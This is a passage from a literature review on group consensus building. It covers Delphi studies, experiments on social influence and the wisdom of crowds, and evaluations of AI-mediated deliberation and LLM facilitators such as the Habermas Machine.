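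*Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) is closer to practice than most of this literature. It combines the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Delphi rounds to involve experts and stakeholders in transport decisions, and concludes that the combination suits complex group decisions. Its more specific findings, however, come from simulations, in which stakeholders' willingness to change strongly affected whether consensus was total or partial, and Delphi worked better with a fairly homogeneous group. The second finding is weak evidence about Delphi itself, because members of a homogeneous group start closer to agreement.

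Most of the evidence on people therefore comes from outside the literature on formal models. Like the models, these experiments have people revise their opinions after feedback, but they seldom use the models' rules for who should change what. They can show how feedback affects groups in general, but not whether one feedback mechanism works better than another.

### Convergence and accuracy in Delphi studies

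The early RAND studies found convergence easily. In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The highest first estimate was 100 times the lowest. After five questionnaires, the highest was two or three times the lowest. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment does not show that the experts were right.

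Dalkey's 1969 report describes ten experiments that tested the accuracy of group estimates, using questions whose answers the researchers knew. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly students, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

Later reviewers disagreed about how far to trust Delphi. Fred Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that it is more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and attributed the consensus mainly to the pressure to conform that members feel when they see the statistical summary of the group's answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted the results of published comparisons.

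| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining independent judgments statistically | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. They also warned that laboratory results are hard to generalize, because laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original in the panel's expertise and the kind of feedback. Delphi was more accurate than simple averages of independent judgments in 12 studies and less accurate in 2. This count doesn't show how large the differences were, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that feedback only makes people conform.

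Woudenberg's explanation matters for consensus models even if it is only partly right, because a program that tells one member how far they are from the collective preference puts the same pressure on that person as a statistical summary puts on the whole group.

Experiments that use questions of fact can distinguish learning from conformity. If members learn, those with the worst first answers should move the most, and the group's answer should get closer to the truth. If they only conform, those furthest from the group should move the most, whether or not they are right. Researchers also need a control group that answers repeatedly without feedback, because people sometimes improve just by thinking again. This test is impossible for matters of taste, such as the students' choice of city, because there is no correct answer.

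Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't eliminate it. In the 1950s, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after everybody else had done so. People still conformed when they answered anonymously, though much less than when they could see each other.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran a controlled experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students were in groups of 12, each alone in a cubicle. They answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw no information about the others' estimates on two questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's estimates on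 the remaining two. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates converged when they could see those of others in their group of 12, and hardly at all when they couldn't. The group's collective error, the distance between its combined estimate and the truth, barely changed, but the truth ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this with an indicator that is 6 when the truth lies between the two middle estimates and 0 when it lies outside all of them. Social influence lowered it by about one. An official who consulted such a group would therefore see a narrow range of estimates and might wrongly rule out the correct value.

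The students also became more confident in their answers than those who saw no one else's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues call this a psychological trap, because the group as a whole was no more accurate. But the students rated their confidence in their own estimates, and Farrell (2011) later found in the same data that these did improve on average, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

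When the screen showed only the average, a few students misreported on purpose, entering absurdly large numbers to see how far they could move the average. The researchers removed these entries from the analysis, but a consensus program that combines scores with a mean would need a rule for handling them.

### The same convergence with different accuracy

Individuals can improve while the group doesn't, and a simple identity explains how. If c is the mean of the estimates, then:

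(c − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − c)²

The last term is the diversity of the estimates. If diversity falls and the error of the mean stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount.

Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The table shows what happens if everyone moves halfway toward the mean, or halfway toward one influential person.

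| | Estimates | Mean | Diversity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40, 60, 80, 120, 250 | 110 | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| Halfway to the mean | 75, 85, 95, 115, 180 | 110 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Halfway to the person at 80 | 60, 70, 80, 100, 165 | 95 | 1,400 | 1,425 |
| Halfway to the person at 250 | 145, 155, 165, 185, 250 | 180 | 1,400 | 7,800 |

In all three cases, the gap between any two people halves, so any measure of agreement based on those gaps rises by the same amount. But the mean is unchanged in the first case, improves in the second and gets much worse in the third.

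Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this difference with people. Participants first answered alone, then saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and could revise their own. Some were in a decentralized network, where everyone had the same number of links, and others were in a centralized one, where one person had far more influence than the rest. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

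Groups in decentralized networks became more accurate, even as their members' answers became more similar. Groups in centralized networks followed the central person, and their answers were as likely to get worse as to get better.

DeGroot's model of repeated averaging explains part of the gain. Estimates of large quantities usually include a few very high values, which pull the mean above the median. As everybody moves toward the mean, the median rises, in the table from 80 to 95. The mean can also improve if the people with better answers are less willing to change them. If the people at 80 and 120 stay put while the other three move halfway toward the mean, the mean falls from 110 to 108. A consensus program would classify the two who stayed put as non-cooperative, even though the group benefits from their stubbornness.

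Lorenz and colleagues may also have found no improvement because their experiment was too small. In a doctoral thesis also titled *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) calibrated DeGroot's model on data from earlier experiments and concluded that theirs was too small to detect the improvement the model predicts. The thesis adds a second experiment on financial forecasts. Its two experiments show that exchanging estimates can make both individuals and groups more accurate under the right conditions.

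Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. They found that the effect of a network's shape on group performance depends on the group's first estimates. Groups did better with decentralized influence when those estimates were spread fairly evenly around their center, and with centralized influence when they included a few extreme values, which was more common.

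Centralized influence helps here because extreme estimates can pull a plain mean far from the truth. If the person at 250 in the table had said 1,000 instead, the mean would be 260, and the other four would all be closer to the truth than the mean. A group that moved toward the estimate of one member chosen at random would then have a four in five chance of improving. A median would limit the effect of extreme estimates without giving anyone extra influence.

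This applies less to consensus models, where preferences lie between 0 and 1 and can't include a value ten times the others. The argument for centralized influence is therefore much weaker. The warning in the table about an influential person still holds, and feedback rules that direct members toward one trusted colleague create that kind of influence.

### How many rounds, and whether to talk

Experiments also suggest that most of the improvement in people's estimates comes from the first revision. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, and then only to 9.8. This fits the argument by Martini and colleagues that repeated averaging on questions of fact adds little after the first round.

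People do not always converge when they see others' views. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) had 59 people answer 15 factual questions, then revise their answers after seeing another person's answer and confidence level. Their model, based on these responses, predicts that a group's opinions may converge or split over repeated exchanges.

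Many of these experiments allowed no discussion. Research has given contradictory results on whether groups do better by exchanging numbers or by talking. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that the question wrongly assumes communication always helps or always harms. In a free discussion, a talkative or persuasive member can become the center of the network without anyone planning it, so Almaatouq and colleagues treat free discussion as centralized and Delphi as relatively decentralized.

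How a group discusses a question also affects its accuracy. *Groups Really Do Make Better Decisions* (Starr, 2026) describes three experiments, led by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand, with 900 people. In the first, groups of four answered numerical questions in a chat room. Groups that broke a question into parts, for example by estimating the steps on each floor of a monument, were more accurate than groups that mainly traded first guesses. In the second, groups told to break questions into parts did better than groups told to average their guesses. In the third, everyone broke questions into parts, and groups still did better than people working alone.

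These results support the objection that averaging leaves out the reasons behind an opinion. The groups that averaged used only the answers their members already had, while the others built a new one. The experiments cover only numerical questions, but a moderator can also ask for reasons when a group is choosing between options. Asking why a student scores Athens at 0.1 might reveal that the flights are too expensive, which the group can do something about.

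### The Habermas Machine

Language models have made it possible to run rounds of feedback on written opinions instead of scores. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. A round on one question took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

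1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
3. The participants ranked these drafts, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
4. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the winner, and the machine wrote revised statements that took account of the critiques.
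5. The participants ranked the revised statements, then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

Here, the collective statement changes to get closer to the members' views, whereas in a formal consensus model the members revise their preferences to get closer to the collective one. The loop has one round of revision and no consensus threshold, and nobody advises participants to change their views.

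To compare the machine with people, the researchers appointed one member of each of 75 groups as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and their statements didn't go through a critique phase. Independent raters also found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's view or at summarizing the opinions fairly.

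Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further test, groups ranked revisions that used the critiques higher than revisions that ignored them, so participants did not simply prefer the later statement.

The participants also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. This is equivalent to one member switching to the majority in every fifth group of five, since each such switch adds 40 points. In the first set of groups, the share with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

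Agreement didn't change in 75 other groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, seeing other people's numbers was enough to bring estimates together. One likely reason is that a stranger's guess at the number of murders is much better evidence about the right answer than a stranger's opinion on the voting age is about what anyone should want. Agreement also rose in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the gain may come more from mediation than from the AI.

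The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of the rounds that started with a disagreement compared with 20% to 26%. By the researchers' measure, the statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced a similar rise in agreement over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. None of these questions has a correct answer, and the system didn't check facts, so the experiments show that people endorsed the statements and came to agree more, but not that their conclusions were good.

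### Facilitators for individuals and for whole groups

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas Machine published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that little empirical work had evaluated such tools. Experiments since then have begun to evaluate them, including one on accuracy.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three job candidates, meaning the one with the most exceptional attributes. Everybody knew four attributes of each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. Judging only from their own information, the three members would each favor a different candidate, so a group could find the best one only by sharing what its members knew.

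A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, a language model sent private messages to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. After each chat message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early favorite, and it intervened only if a score was above 70 out of 100. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

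| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages expressing agreement, compared with no facilitator | – | 57% more | 59% more |

Both kinds of facilitation raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. This is a large gain, but the measure combines accuracy and agreement. A group counted as a failure if two members chose the best candidate and one didn't, and members earned a bonus only if the whole group voted for the best candidate. A facilitator who only helped the last member agree with the other two would therefore also raise the success rate.

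The private messages may have worked partly in this way. Groups that received them shared only slightly more private information than groups without a facilitator, a difference that was not statistically significant, yet they succeeded as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitation may help groups turn limited information into a unanimous vote. Knowing how many members chose the best candidate, or which candidate won a majority, would help separate the two effects.

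The facilitated groups made better decisions, but participants rated the discussion, the sharing of information and their own mental effort about the same in all three conditions. They preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on seven of eight questions, and some who received private messages disliked that the others had received different ones. This is a reason for consensus programs that send each member separate advice to let everyone see all of it.

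### Reflection before the discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026), used a language model before the discussion instead of during it. Their experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, who discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid or police use of facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for any side. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

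The researchers scored the discussions on an index of how well people justify their positions, how they treat counterarguments and whether they look for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31, where d is the difference divided by the typical spread between groups) or reflected in writing (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

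The same model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores could favor the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked them against a second model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found the scores reliable.

They also measured the gap between the two most extreme members of each group, the largest-gap measure from the section on measurement. On a seven-point scale, the discussion narrowed this gap by 0.37 in the video groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, these reductions are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, so the discussion itself accounted for most of the convergence.

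Participants changed their opinions by the same amount overall in all three conditions, but those who talked to the chatbot made more of that change before the discussion. At that stage, 30% of them revised their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The chatbot improved the arguments, but the experiment doesn't show whether better arguments lead to better policies.

### Agreement and satisfaction

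Consensus degrees don't measure whether members are satisfied, so *Group Decision-Making System with Sentiment Analysis of Discussion Chat* has members rate the result themselves. In its example, a group chooses a restaurant after a short chat. The program scores the tone of each person's messages, combines these scores with their votes and ranks the restaurants. Each member then rates, from 0 to 10, how much they agree with the result and how sure they are, and the program merges the two ratings into one feedback score.

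Asking for feedback is the right approach, but the program then measures how similar the scores are, using the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores). It reports high consensus if the range is 2 or less. If everyone firmly rejected the restaurant with equally low scores, the range would be 0 and the program would report high consensus. The range can also miss a small minority. If two people in a group of ten gave the lowest possible score and the other eight all gave 9, the range would still be 0. The average and the lowest score would reveal both problems.

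The program adds the tone of the chat to the votes, so a member who writes enthusiastically has more effect on the ranking than one who wants the same restaurant just as much but writes drily. Tone is more useful as a sign that a moderator should ask a member a question.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said after 60% of the rounds that their view hadn't changed. Yet after two thirds of the rounds, they said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. At least some participants must therefore have preferred the group's statement to their own without changing their minds. Comparing only their positions before and after would not have captured this satisfaction.

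Some newer designs collect this information from the start. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes a program that proposes options and has members approve or reject each one, using an acceptance-based procedure much like the one in *Composite Consensus-Building Process*. A member's approval of a specific proposal is better evidence that they will support it than a shift in their score toward the group's.
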